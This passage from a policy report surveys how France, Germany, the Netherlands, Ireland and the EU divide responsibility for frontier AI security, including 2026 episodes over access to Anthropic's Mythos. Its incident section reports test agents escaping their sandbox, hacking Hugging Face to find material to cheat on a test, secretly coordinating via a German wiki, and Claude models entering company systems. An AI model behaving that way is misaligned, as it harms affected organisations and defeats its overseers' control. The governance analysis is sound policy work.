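France runs much of this work from the prime minister's office. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN) prepares security decisions there and includes the cybersecurity agency ANSSI. The French Senate put the SGDSN's 2026 budget at €318 million, up €23 million from 2025. The budget also covers the government's classified networks and work against foreign manipulation of online debate. The Senate called 2026 a pivotal year for ANSSI, which has to carry out a new national cybersecurity strategy and prepare for the NIS2 rules, so frontier AI is one of its many tasks.

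In January 2025 the French government created INESIA, the national institute for evaluating AI and its security. INESIA has no legal personality. It coordinates ANSSI, the computing research institute Inria, the national measurement laboratory and a group of data scientists who help French regulators. The SGDSN and a department of the economy ministry steer it. INESIA analyses systemic risks to national security, evaluates how well models perform and supports the regulation of AI.

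France could set up INESIA quickly because the people and laboratories already existed. But they also have other work, so INESIA can test only as many models as its members can spare staff for.

ANSSI handled 4,386 security events in 2024, 15% more than in 2023, according to the record of a 2025 hearing in the Assemblée nationale. Its investigations also helped confirm that Russia was behind attacks on ministries, local authorities and companies between 2020 and 2024. ANSSI does not strike back, because France separates network defence from offensive operations, which it leaves to the armed forces' cyber command and the intelligence services. Since 2013, French law has allowed state services to enter the computers behind a serious attack to neutralise it, under conditions that the prime minister sets.

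The agencies meet in a cyber crisis coordination centre called C4. ANSSI (2026) lists C4 among its partners, along with the section of the Paris prosecutor's office that handles cybercrime. If AI agents attacked French hospitals, ANSSI would help remove the agents from the hospitals' networks, the agencies in C4 would compare what they knew about the attacker, and the prosecutor could open a criminal case.

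The SGDSN comes closer than any other office in the four countries to being responsible for risks from advanced AI, since it contains the cyber agency, co-directs the evaluators at INESIA and works for the prime minister. But its mandate covers national security in general, and it shares control of INESIA with officials whose main concern is business.

### Germany's new institute

Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to found an AI institute. Chancellor Friedrich Merz chairs the council, which brings together ministers and security agencies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz*. The government created the council in 2025 to coordinate security policy and produce joint threat assessments, according to *Sicherheitsrat muss Cyberraum in den Blick nehmen* (2025) by the industry association Bitkom.

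The institute, AISI Deutschland, began work in Berlin on 31 August. For now it consists of experts from two existing authorities. dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* reports that the cybersecurity agency BSI covers "security", meaning protection against attack and misuse. The Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates telecoms and energy networks, covers "safety", meaning unintended failures. The article's examples are a self-driving car that notices an obstacle too late and a medical AI that misses a tumour.

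Frontier models do not fit this division well. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real companies' systems during tests, although nobody had planned it. Each intrusion was both a cyberattack, which is the BSI's responsibility, and an unintended failure, which is the Bundesnetzagentur's. dpa-AFX cites these incidents as evidence that the boundary is not always clear. The two authorities can work on such a case together, but somebody has to decide which of them briefs the government first.

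The institute advises the government and cannot order a provider to do anything. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, support this advisory role because a developer is more likely to show an unreleased model to a scientific partner than to a regulator. They worry that the present arrangement undermines the role, since both founding authorities have enforcement powers. For example, the Bundesnetzagentur could use what a developer told the institute in confidence to ask the Commission to act against that developer under the AI Act.

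They propose letting the institute share general findings with the two authorities but withhold confidential details about particular developers. This would probably improve access, but it could also keep important information from the authorities. If the institute discovered that a model could break into software that German hospitals use, the BSI would need the very details the developer wanted to protect. An agreement with developers would therefore need an exception for urgent dangers.

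The institute's scope is also unsettled. The council's decision seems to refer mainly to cybersecurity, while the proposals that Pralle and colleagues review would add chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and loss of control. They argue that the institute should also examine specialised models outside the AI Act's systemic-risk category, such as genome-trained models that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. A security institute has good reason to do so, because specialised models can be dangerous too. But each added field needs its own experts, because a cybersecurity specialist cannot judge whether advice about a virus would work in a laboratory.

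### German staffing and the institute's reports

Those experts are expensive. The UK AI Security Institute, which Germany treats as a model, has a budget of £66 million a year and can offer higher salaries than the rest of the British civil service. German proposals range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year, but the government had not settled the German institute's legal form or finances when Pralle and colleagues wrote in August. The German institute starts from a modest base. Kühn (2025), in *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben*, counted about 30 staff at the BSI's Saarbrücken site, which houses two AI units.

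German law makes recruitment harder because bodies that depend on federal funding may not normally pay their staff more than comparable federal employees. Pralle and colleagues suggest making the institute a state-owned limited company, like SPRIND, the federal agency that funds high-risk inventions. SPRIND can set higher salaries when it has compelling reasons, and it may manage 30% of its yearly federal allocation flexibly across financial years. The government would still own the company and appoint its director, and could give it instructions. Pralle and colleagues acknowledge that SPRIND's freedoms come from a special law, so parliament would have to grant them to the institute too.

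Bitkom (2026) wants the institute to send regular reports on frontier AI to the chancellery, the National Security Council and the digital, interior and defence ministries. This would give every important office the same information but would not settle who has to act on it. The interior and digital ministries currently share the lead.

### German warnings and the limits on striking back

The BSI warns government and business about technical threats and helps with serious incidents. Two intelligence services add information about the people behind these threats. The BND works abroad, and the BfV investigates espionage and sabotage inside Germany. In December 2025 the government used intelligence findings to accuse Russian military intelligence of a cyberattack on Germany's air traffic control company. It also accused Russia of using deepfakes in a campaign to influence that year's federal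 election.

For ordinary companies, the evidence of AI-assisted attacks is less clear. *Nur jedes zehnte Unternehmen gegen KI-gestützte Angriffe gerüstet* presents a 2026 survey by the BSI and the TÜV association of more than 500 German firms. In the previous year, 6% of the firms had a confirmed case of an attack or attempted fraud involving AI, and another 11% suspected one. Firms cannot tell from a convincing phishing email whether a person or a model wrote it, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

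Neither the BSI nor the BfV can arrest anyone. German law keeps the intelligence services separate from the police, and most police officers work for the 16 federal states. In June 2026 the interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, brought a bill to parliament to create a legal basis for active cyber defence. He called it a switch from reconnaissance to defence in *Rede des Bundesministers des Innern, Alexander Dobrindt, zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026). No EU body can give a German agency the power to disable an attacker's server, because the treaties leave such powers to the member states.

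### The Netherlands

The Netherlands has strong intelligence services but had not founded an institute for testing frontier models by the end of 2025. Its general intelligence service, the AIVD, has more than 2,000 staff and shares a unit for interception and hacking with its military counterpart, the MIVD. Both may break into computers with a minister's permission, which an independent committee must normally review before the operation starts. Since July 2024, a temporary law has relaxed some of these advance checks for investigations of countries with offensive cyber programmes, but requires closer supervision during operations.

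In May 2025 the two services announced that a previously unknown Russian group, which they named Laundry Bear, had stolen the work contact details of Dutch police employees. They described the group's methods so that other organisations could look for it. An AI institute could not have produced this warning, because its tests may show that a model can write attack code, but not which foreign service is using the model or whom that service has chosen to attack.

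An intelligence service that sees attackers using a new model may not know what else the model can do. The Dutch intelligence service AIVD has relevant technical knowledge, and in 2023 it published advice on protecting AI systems against attacks such as poisoned training data. But testing whether a commercial model can carry out an attack on its own requires access to the model and a team that does this regularly.

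The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the justice ministry, warns Dutch organisations about technical threats and helps them during incidents. The National Coordinator for Counterterrorism and Security publishes a yearly assessment of digital threats to the Netherlands. Both can deal with AI as part of their ordinary work, but neither has the general task of preparing the country for risks from advanced AI.

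### Ireland

Ireland is a useful example of a small state's capacity. Its National Cyber Security Centre had about 25 staff when a ransomware attack hit the health service in May 2021. Two months later, the government decided to expand the centre to at least 70 staff within five years. Even a team of that size would have to cover every kind of cyber threat to the country.

Ireland has no separate civilian intelligence service. The national police, the Garda Síochána, handle state security as well as crime, and the armed forces have their own intelligence branch. The police can take limited action against foreign attackers. In September 2021 they seized internet domains used by the gang behind the hospital attack, which disrupted further attacks but left the gang itself beyond their reach.

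Several of the largest AI companies have their European headquarters in Dublin, but the Commission is still responsible for supervising them as providers of frontier models.

### Authorities under the AI Act

Ireland was also among the first member states to name the authorities that the AI Act requires. According to Mondaq's *Ireland Adopts Distributed Model For AI Oversight*, it chose fifteen, including the central bank, the railway regulator and the health service, and planned a National AI Office to coordinate them. These bodies police products, so the central bank might examine whether a lender's software treats applicants unlawfully, but it is not expected to find out whether a frontier model can shut down a power station. Ireland could therefore meet its duties under the Act early without anyone to test frontier models.

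Most other states missed the 2 August 2025 deadline to name their authorities. ECO News' *Portugal is not alone* (2025) reported that only seven of the 27 were on the Commission's official list a month later. Germany's parliament took up its implementing law only in June 2026. The law makes the Bundesnetzagentur the central authority among several, according to Bitkom's *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026).

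In November 2026, Politico counted sixteen states that had missed the deadline, according to the Greek business news site ot.gr. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had not chosen an authority. The Commission confirmed that another ten governments had taken only provisional decisions that needed formal approval. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission to start formal proceedings against the states that had not met their obligations.

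The count is a poor guide to how well these states could handle an attack. Belgium is one of the six with no AI Act authority, but it has had a national cybersecurity centre for about a decade. The delay in designating authorities does more to weaken the Act's own checks. According to The Brussels Times, national authorities enforce the bans on certain AI practices, except for some systems that the AI Office covers. If a police force in one of the six states claimed that a banned system served national security, no designated authority could dispute the claim under the Act. These states also lack the usual channel for asking the Commission to investigate a worrying model.

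### Cooperation between AI institutes

National evaluators work together mainly through an international network that the United States, the United Kingdom, France, the European Commission and six other members launched in November 2024. Germany was not a founding member. It had supported the idea of such institutes at a summit in Seoul that May, but took more than two years to found its own, AISI Deutschland. According to Pralle and colleagues, joint statements with the United Kingdom and France indicate that the institute is meant to join the network, and its staff had begun exchanges with both countries and the AI Office by August 2026.

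Members of the network compare test methods and sometimes run the same tests. In the first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested a version of Meta's Llama model, partly to learn how to make their results comparable. A 2025 exercise tested AI agents, and its participants included France and the Commission. This work matters because two teams can test the same model and reach different conclusions if one gives it better tools or more attempts.

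The network is much less useful in an emergency. No treaty requires its members to warn one another. Llama was easy to share because Meta had published its weights, but an institute that tests an unreleased model may have promised the developer to keep the results confidential. The British institute might then learn that a model is dangerous before Germany does, but be able to pass on only a general warning.

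Cyber agencies also cooperate directly. In November 2023, British and American agencies, together with agencies from sixteen other countries, including France's ANSSI and Germany's BSI, issued guidelines for developing AI securely. In 2024, ANSSI and the BSI published joint advice on AI programming assistants. These publications help companies protect their systems but do not give governments early knowledge of what a new model can do.

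### Intelligence partnerships outside the Union

The Five Eyes, the best-known group for sharing intelligence outside the EU institutions, consists of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It has had no EU member since Britain left the Union. Denmark, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden have worked together on intercepting and decrypting signals in a group called Maximator, whose existence became public in 2020. The Counter Terrorism Group connects the security services of all EU states with those of Britain, Norway and Switzerland, but concentrates on terrorism.

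These partnerships depend on trust and on having something to offer in return. A service that regularly supplies good intelligence can usually expect more back, which favours the Netherlands over Ireland. Trust can decline for political reasons. In October 2025 the heads of the AIVD and the MIVD told a newspaper that they had become more careful about what they shared with American services and were working more closely with some European ones.

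Greater caution towards Washington has a particular drawback for frontier AI, because American agencies are close to most of the leading developers and may be the first to learn of a stolen model or a foreign hacking campaign. European services can replace some American intelligence with their own, but not as easily an early warning from a developer in California.

### States without their own evaluators

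A government that cannot test a model has to rely on others' tests. The developer's own safety report is often the first source, but the developer decides what to test and has a product to sell. Foreign institutes are more independent, though they choose models and questions with their own governments in mind. Pralle and colleagues conclude that even Germany will remain "substantially dependent" on what foreign partners are willing to share until it has built its own capacity. They add that the British institute itself may struggle to get access to unreleased models.

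The AI Office can demand test records that no national agency could obtain, but it may not be allowed to share them, and it might not prioritize a danger to one small state. The evaluation capacity the European Commission plans for 2027 should help small states. The Commission intends it to build on know-how emerging in the member states, so its quality will depend partly on how well institutes such as INESIA and AISI Deutschland perform until then.

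Suppose a partner tells the Irish government that a new AI model has found a serious flaw in the software Irish hospitals use for scans. The government must decide whether to disconnect the software, which would delay treatment. Without its own evaluators, it cannot check how reliably the model exploits the flaw or whether the hospitals' version is vulnerable. It could ask the software's manufacturer, a university or a private security firm, if the partner allows it to share the warning.

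A small state does not need to repeat every test that Britain or France runs. Even a handful of specialists who understand the results and have the security clearance to receive them would help a great deal. They could ask the partner how many attempts the model needed and under what conditions, then tell the hospitals whether the danger justified turning off the scans.

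## How responsibility worked in 2026: Claude Mythos and the agent incidents

Two episodes in 2026 tested this division of work. In the first, European authorities spent five months trying to get access to Mythos, Anthropic's model with advanced hacking capabilities. In the second, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' systems. Neither episode shut down a hospital or a power grid, so they show more about supervision and assessment than about emergency response.

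| Task | Access to Mythos | Agent incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising providers | The Commission negotiated with Anthropic from the spring | The Commission sent general questions in August and questions about the incidents in November |
| Assessing models and threats | The British institute tested early, ENISA by 10 September | The AI Act's scientific panel met on 9 October. The Commission still had no full list of incidents in November |
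| Warning and coordinating | CERT-EU published general advice in April | Both companies briefed the Commission by 31 July, but it learned of some incidents from the press |
| Responding | No known attack required a response | Hugging Face contained the intrusion itself, before OpenAI knew of it |

### Anthropic's restricted release

When Anthropic presented Mythos in April 2026, it gave the model only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The aim was to let them repair important software before similar capabilities became widely available. According to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, the first participants were mainly American and included government agencies, companies and several banks. The UK AI Security Institute could also test the model, but the EU's requests for access made no progress for weeks.

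Henna Virkkunen later explained why such models worried her in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*. Knowledge of a major software flaw can cost more than €1 million on the grey market, she said, but advanced AI can produce a way to exploit a flaw in minutes or hours at a fraction of the cost of human experts. European defenders without access to Mythos could not check what it would find in their own software.

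In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Virkkunen, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. They warned that EU cybersecurity rules were not ready for the new AI hacking tools and asked that ENISA be given access. Parliament's internal market committee also invited Anthropic to a hearing on 6 May. The company declined, citing short notice, and the committee could not compel it to attend.

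The officials who did attend used calmer language than the letter. Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, said her office had held talks with Anthropic but still had no access, according to LaCasse in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Her office had concluded from its own analysis that Mythos had "significant capabilities", and she expected other models to catch up soon. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, predicted a few painful years but no "doomsday", because companies were already using less sophisticated models to repair flaws.

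Despina Spanou, an official in the Commission's digital department, wanted to "de-mystify" Mythos and get basic security right. She had a point, because only 21 of the 27 member states had by then written the NIS2 Directive into national law. A hospital that has not installed last year's security updates is vulnerable even to models much weaker than Mythos. But better basic security would not have shown Europeans which unknown flaws Mythos could find.

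### Two offers of access

In May, George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs OpenAI's programme for governments, wrote to the Commission and the member states to offer access to a new model that could find and exploit security flaws. KFGO reported that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier contrasted OpenAI, which was "proactively offering" access, with Anthropic, where he said it was too early to speculate about access.

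The Commission had not yet decided who would use the model. Regnier named ENISA, the AI Office and the Commission's digital department as possible recipients, according to The Decoder. The choice mattered because ENISA helps defenders, while the AI Office supervises the company that makes the model.

Commission representatives travelled to San Francisco in late May to negotiate with Anthropic. The following weekend, Anthropic told the Commission it would let ENISA join Project Glasswing, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

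ENISA still could not use the model. In *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, Pisonero Hernández reports, citing a source, that both sides first had to agree on how to guarantee "secure access" on the European side. It was also unsettled, heise online reported, how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used Mythos. Anthropic had reason to fear a leak of a dangerous model. ENISA holds sensitive reports about flaws in European systems and would not want a foreign company to see them.

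### The American export restriction

The American government then made the negotiations harder. It prohibited foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 (a later version) and Fable 5 (the same model with more restrictions). Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that Anthropic had to switch both off worldwide, and that even its employees outside the United States could not use them. The government lifted the ban on 30 June. Fable 5 became widely available again, but Mythos 5 went only to approved American organisations.

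The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* links the months of delay to these orders, and an unnamed EU official conceded that the problem could arise again. The orders cannot explain all of the delay, because Anthropic had not offered the EU access in April or most of May, and the two sides argued for months about the terms. ENISA's access became public ten weeks after the restrictions ended, but Mythos 5 remained American-only for a time after 30 June, so it is hard to say how much of those ten weeks was due to Washington and how much to the negotiations.

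Either way, an American security decision affected what a European agency could test more than Article 2(3) of the AI Act did. No European government had invoked national security to deny the Commission or ENISA access to Mythos.

### Access by agreement

On 10 September, Regnier confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it, "following our constructive collaboration with Anthropic". ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released on 3 September with a warning about its cyber capabilities. ENISA had waited about a week for access to Astra, compared with five months for Mythos from Anthropic's announcement.

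By September the Commission also had a legal route to model access through Article 92. The detailed rules on how providers must give that access had been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Some press coverage confused this route with voluntary access. The Next Web described ENISA's access as voluntary but also presented it as an early example of Article 55 in practice, saying the article lets regulators examine models. Article 55 only places duties on providers, and the power to examine their models belongs to the Commission, not ENISA.

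ENISA's access to Mythos appears to have come through an agreement. Anthropic offered it two months before the Commission could demand anything, and the Commission credited collaboration and announced no formal demand. The terms also suggest an agreement, because ENISA may use Mythos only for defence, according to Techzine, whereas an evaluation under Article 92 would have been for supervision.

The Commission's upcoming powers may still have influenced Anthropic. Regnier had said in May that once they began, the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos. But the letter from Parliament and a competitor's offer could also have influenced the company, and the Commission has not said whether pressure made any difference.

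A formal demand might have led to a dispute anyway, because the Act covers only models on the Union market and Anthropic could have argued that Mythos was not on it. That argument weakened as the programme grew to about 200 organisations, including ENISA and NATO, which has its headquarters in Brussels. Agreeing to supply European users may have strengthened the Commission's claim to supervise the model.

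### What access left undone

According to Techzine, ENISA received a version that was already out of date, not the newer Mythos 5.1. An insider said the British institute did not get 5.1 either. A new version can have different capabilities and safeguards, so ENISA's results may not apply to Mythos 5.1. If European testers have to negotiate for months to get each version, they will always be behind.

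No one has explained what would happen if ENISA found a serious problem in Anthropic's safeguards. Only the AI Office could pursue such a problem. The September announcement named only ENISA as having access, so it is uncertain whether the AI Office, which would have to judge the model's compliance, had itself tested Mythos.

National agencies could approach the companies without waiting for ENISA, and OpenAI had written to their governments directly. Bloomberg described ENISA as the first EU agency to get Mythos, which leaves open whether a national body such as France's ANSSI, Germany's BSI or a banking supervisor had access earlier. A week after Anthropic's offer to ENISA, Germany decided to create its own AI institute, though the timing alone does not show that Mythos was the reason. Some banks made their own preparations. BNP Paribas, for example, expanded its partnership with the French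 AI company Mistral, heise online reported.

### The agents that escaped from tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the cyber capabilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that it had not yet released. Agents running on these models left the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a New York company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's explanation in *Hugging Face lance un appel officiel en faveur d'une transparence totale*, they were looking for material to help them cheat on the test. ECO puts the number of agents at more than 700.

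On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had entered the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had intended its models to attack anyone. The tests were commercial product development and did not serve an exclusively national security purpose, so the exclusion in Article 2(3) did not prevent the Commission from acting.

Hugging Face, the victim, handled the most urgent work. It detected the intrusion with its own AI system and contained it. According to Reuters' *L'Alabama ouvre une enquête sur OpenAI après le piratage de Hugging Face*, OpenAI realised what its agents had done only well afterwards, when the FBI had already been alerted. The FBI was the natural choice because both companies were American. If the agents had copied Europeans' personal data, Hugging Face would normally also have had to notify a European data protection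 authority within 72 hours, unless the breach was unlikely to put those people at risk.

### Who told the Commission

On 31 July, Commission officials told reporters that both companies had informed them of the incidents before making them public. In *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Foo quotes one official as saying that the Commission might follow up "more formally". OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its models had played a role in the Hugging Face attack, so the Commission must have heard from it before then, but only after Hugging Face had dealt with the intrusion. That was too late to stop the attack, though the information could help prevent another.

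Virkkunen was less satisfied by November. She told Portuguese journalists that the Commission had received incident reports but did not have the full picture, and that it had learned of some cases from the press. She said other companies had also had incidents, and that developers sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

The officials' account in July and Virkkunen's in November can both be accurate, because more incidents came to light after July. But her last point exposes a weakness in the Code of Practice, whose five-day deadline for reporting a serious breach starts only when the provider learns that its model was involved. If OpenAI notices an intrusion a month late and reports it the next day, it has met the deadline. Requiring faster reports would not help much unless developers also monitor their agents better.

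### European systems affected

The clearest European case involved a German wiki. OpenAI acknowledged in September that its agents had used the wiki to coordinate with one another (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*). The company had kept quiet about it for weeks. Euronews called this a hijacking in *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026), though using a website as a message board is much less serious than disabling it.

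This case also shows how a small incident could go unreported. The NIS2 Directive would probably not cover a wiki run by volunteers, so the operators would have no duty under that law to report the incident to the German authorities. They might also mistake the agents' messages for ordinary spam. Only OpenAI would then know that an escaped AI agent was involved, and the BSI and the Commission would depend on the company to tell them.

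Some campaigners describe the European incidents in more alarming terms. Uuk reports that an open letter to EU leaders from three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, said capable AI systems had attacked European IT systems in loss-of-control incidents. The German wiki gives this claim some support, but the campaigners were arguing for stricter enforcement, and the Commission was still trying to find out how many incidents had affected Europe. There may be more than the public cases suggest, or those cases may be most of them. Foo's report on Anthropic's disclosure did not say where the three companies involved were based.

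### The Commission's questions in November

In July the Commission did not yet have its enforcement powers. According to Constantin, Virkkunen told the AI Act's scientific panel on 9 October that the Commission had also asked, in the general security requests it sent at the end of August, whether models ran in environments they could not break out of.

According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting that day on loss-of-control incidents. Its members also discussed whether people can still monitor what advanced models are doing, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors.

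The October report of an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic came from Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). According to Constantin, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen dates the questions specifically about the incidents to 6 November, so the October coverage may have described the broader requests as an investigation of the hacks.

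According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, the Commission asked the two companies in November:

- how many incidents had occurred
- what kinds of incident had occurred in Europe
- which models had caused them
- how the companies had changed their practices afterwards

In a report that Uuk summarises, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission also wanted information about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If people cannot follow what an agent is doing, its developer may not notice an escape, and even an honest company would then send the Commission incomplete reports.

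The Commission's questions were sensible but late. It sent them more than fifteen weeks after OpenAI confirmed its models' role, though some covered facts that a regulator would want in the first days. In the United States, a group of states had written to OpenAI by August demanding that it stop the kind of testing that led to the attack until it could show that it was able to control such testing. Alabama's attorney general opened a consumer protection investigation the same month. By then, the American states had not established more facts than the Commission, but they had made a specific demand about the dangerous activity.

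Staffing probably explains part of the delay. The whole AI Office has about 125 employees, according to The New Indian Express, and they have many other rules to enforce. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, called for more technical staff and for political backing so the office could act quickly.

By late November, the AI Office had taken the lead in questioning the two providers about Europe, but no European authority had publicly taken charge of finding and helping the affected organisations. ENISA and the national response teams would be better suited to that work, though they would need the companies' list of affected systems, which the Commission was still trying to obtain.

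### Whether the AI Act covers a test that goes wrong

Four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, argue that the current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". The Commission disagrees. Regnier said it could enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards against a provider that loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market, for example through a cyberattack.

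The wording of Article 2(8) supports the lawmakers, because it excludes research, testing and development on AI systems and models before their release. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but an unplanned escape fits the Act's definition of that term poorly, even though an agent that breaks into a real company is certainly operating outside the laboratory. Article 3 defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, carried out to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

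The Commission has a better argument about models that are already on the market. The exclusion ends when a model is released, and one of the two models in the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, was not described as unreleased. If OpenAI had already offered it in Europe, the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applied to it, and OpenAI could not avoid that duty by running the model in an internal test. The case for covering the unreleased model is weaker and would have to rest on the provider's duties during development or on the view that both models were stages of the same model.

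Regnier's statement is also broader than the Act's text, which does not cover an unreleased model solely because it affects the internal market. A court would have to decide whether such an effect is enough, and a provider that prefers to cooperate may never bring the case.

None of this settles who would pay for the damage. The four lawmakers point out that the EU has shelved a proposed law to make it easier to hold AI providers liable. A wiki operator who wanted compensation would have to sue under existing national law and prove what the agents had done, largely from records the developer holds.

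### An attack on the Union's own systems

On 19 November the Commission confirmed that someone had used AI tools in a cyberattack on EU institutions, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *EU xác nhận bị tấn công mạng bằng trí tuệ nhân tạo*. Regnier said the authorities had first detected the attack on 22 October. It was the first such attack the EU had publicly disclosed.

The Union could respond directly because the networks were its own, and CERT-EU did not need an invitation from a national government. The Union took some applications offline and restored most of them, but some still did not work four weeks after the discovery. Politico reported that the attack lasted at least ten days and affected translation tools, expense claims and databases for salaries and timesheets. The Commission declined to confirm the report.

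The Commission did not say who was behind the attack or how they carried it out. If its investigators can identify the model the attackers used, the AI Office could ask the provider to search its records for the attackers' accounts. Unusually, the Commission would then be both the victim and, through the AI Office, the provider's supervisor.

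## The case for and against moving responsibility to the Union

If the attackers who hit the Union's own institutions in October 2026 had hit a hospital in Latvia instead, the Union could not have helped until it was invited. After a year of such incidents, several governments, members of the European Parliament and researchers wanted the Union to do more about frontier AI, though they differed on what it should do.

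### The Dublin meeting and the weeks after it

On 13 November 2026 the heads of state and government met in Dublin for their first summit on AI, much of which was about money. Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026) reported that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said Europe's technological sovereignty needed at least €500 billion of investment, and that nobody had expected a major decision from the summit.

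The leaders discussed security separately with Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 and warned about AI's risks. Von der Leyen had said beforehand that they would talk about AI escaping human control (Calea Europeană's *Von der Leyen*). A preparatory note warned that cyber risks could affect critical infrastructure and essential services (InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI*, 2026). António Costa, who chairs the European Council, called clear oversight a condition for public trust and wanted the Union to use its experience with the AI Act to help shape international standards. The leaders agreed to return to AI on 5 February 2027 (The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*), but announced no change in who is responsible for security.

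Finland, Estonia and Hungary made more specific proposals. Finland and Estonia asked in a letter before the summit for EU-level arrangements to respond to serious AI incidents, and for an independent European ability to evaluate the most advanced models. In October, Hungary had proposed a network of national contact points for cases where a provider loses control of a model. It also wanted a group of independent evaluators who already have security clearance. Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* reports both proposals, citing Politico.

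When ministers met in Brussels on 1 December, Hungary's technology minister wanted the EU to take a common position and start work on an international agreement, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. Estonia's minister called for a global understanding of emerging risks, while Poland's asked for more investment and an automated response to cyber threats. A global agreement might restrain developers outside Europe, but it would not settle who in Europe has to warn the Latvian hospital.

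### The case for giving the Union more responsibility

The European Commission made a general version of this case in its internal security strategy, *ProtectEU* (2025), which states that governments' ability to protect their citizens increasingly depends on a unified European approach. CERRE's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026) calls for more unity on national security and export controls, so that Europe can use its leading companies and research centres as leverage.

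Three AI policy organisations made more concrete proposals in an open letter to the European Council in November. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk's summary, the organisations ask the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also want the Union to be able to verify providers' claims about their computing power and test results, and to support a Canadian proposal for an international Technology Stability Board.

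None of these texts amounts to a demand for a European police force or intelligence service. The general argument for moving responsibility to the Union goes further than most of its supporters do:

1. Threats from frontier models cross borders.
2. Few member states can evaluate such models.
3. Providers deal more readily with one large counterpart than with 27 governments.
4. Therefore the Union should take over more of the responsibility for these threats.

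Hardly anyone disputes that threats from AI cross borders. Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, told a conference in Tallinn that AI does not stop at state borders (UA.News' *Estonian PM urges Europe to develop its own AI capacity*). But terrorism and ransomware also cross borders, and national services have fought both by working together without a central command. Supporters of moving responsibility to the Union can reply that such cooperation leaves every country exposed when one government is slow to act. If one country ignores a flaw in hospital software, attackers can use its hospitals to get into those in other countries. This risk is a good reason for common security rules and compulsory warnings, much of which the Union already has in the NIS2 Directive, but a weaker reason for a central body to command the response.

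Europe's uneven national capacities strongly support the second premise. Even Germany opened its institute only in August 2026. The obvious objection is that the Union, with a unit of 36 people, can't evaluate many models either. According to Agenda Digitale's *Frontier AI in UE, la strada per la sovranità* (2026), the AI Office's forum of more than 100 experts also found that the internal use of unreleased models leaves public authorities with an incomplete picture of the risks, a problem that extra staff would not solve.

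*Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, treats this weakness as a reason to build up the AI Office so that it can test offensive cyber capabilities itself instead of relying on developers' claims. That reply is convincing. If a competent team needs 50 specialists, 27 national teams would need 1,350, and most of them would be testing the same few models. The AI Act also gives the Commission, but not national agencies, a legal right to examine models on the market.

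There is much less evidence for the third premise. In 2026 the Union waited five months for access to Mythos, while the British institute, which represents a smaller market, tested it early. Technical skill and an existing relationship seem to have mattered more than market size. Supporters of moving responsibility to the Union can fairly answer that the Commission had no enforcement powers until August, so Mythos was a poor test of what it can obtain with them.

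The provider did not always make the decision. The Record notes that the United States temporarily restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as well as Anthropic's models. A united Europe might bargain better with Washington, as CERRE hopes. Its most obvious source of leverage is ASML, the Dutch company whose machines make the most advanced computer chips, but the Dutch government decides on ASML's export licences, so the Union could use that leverage only if the Netherlands agreed.

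### The case for keeping responsibility national

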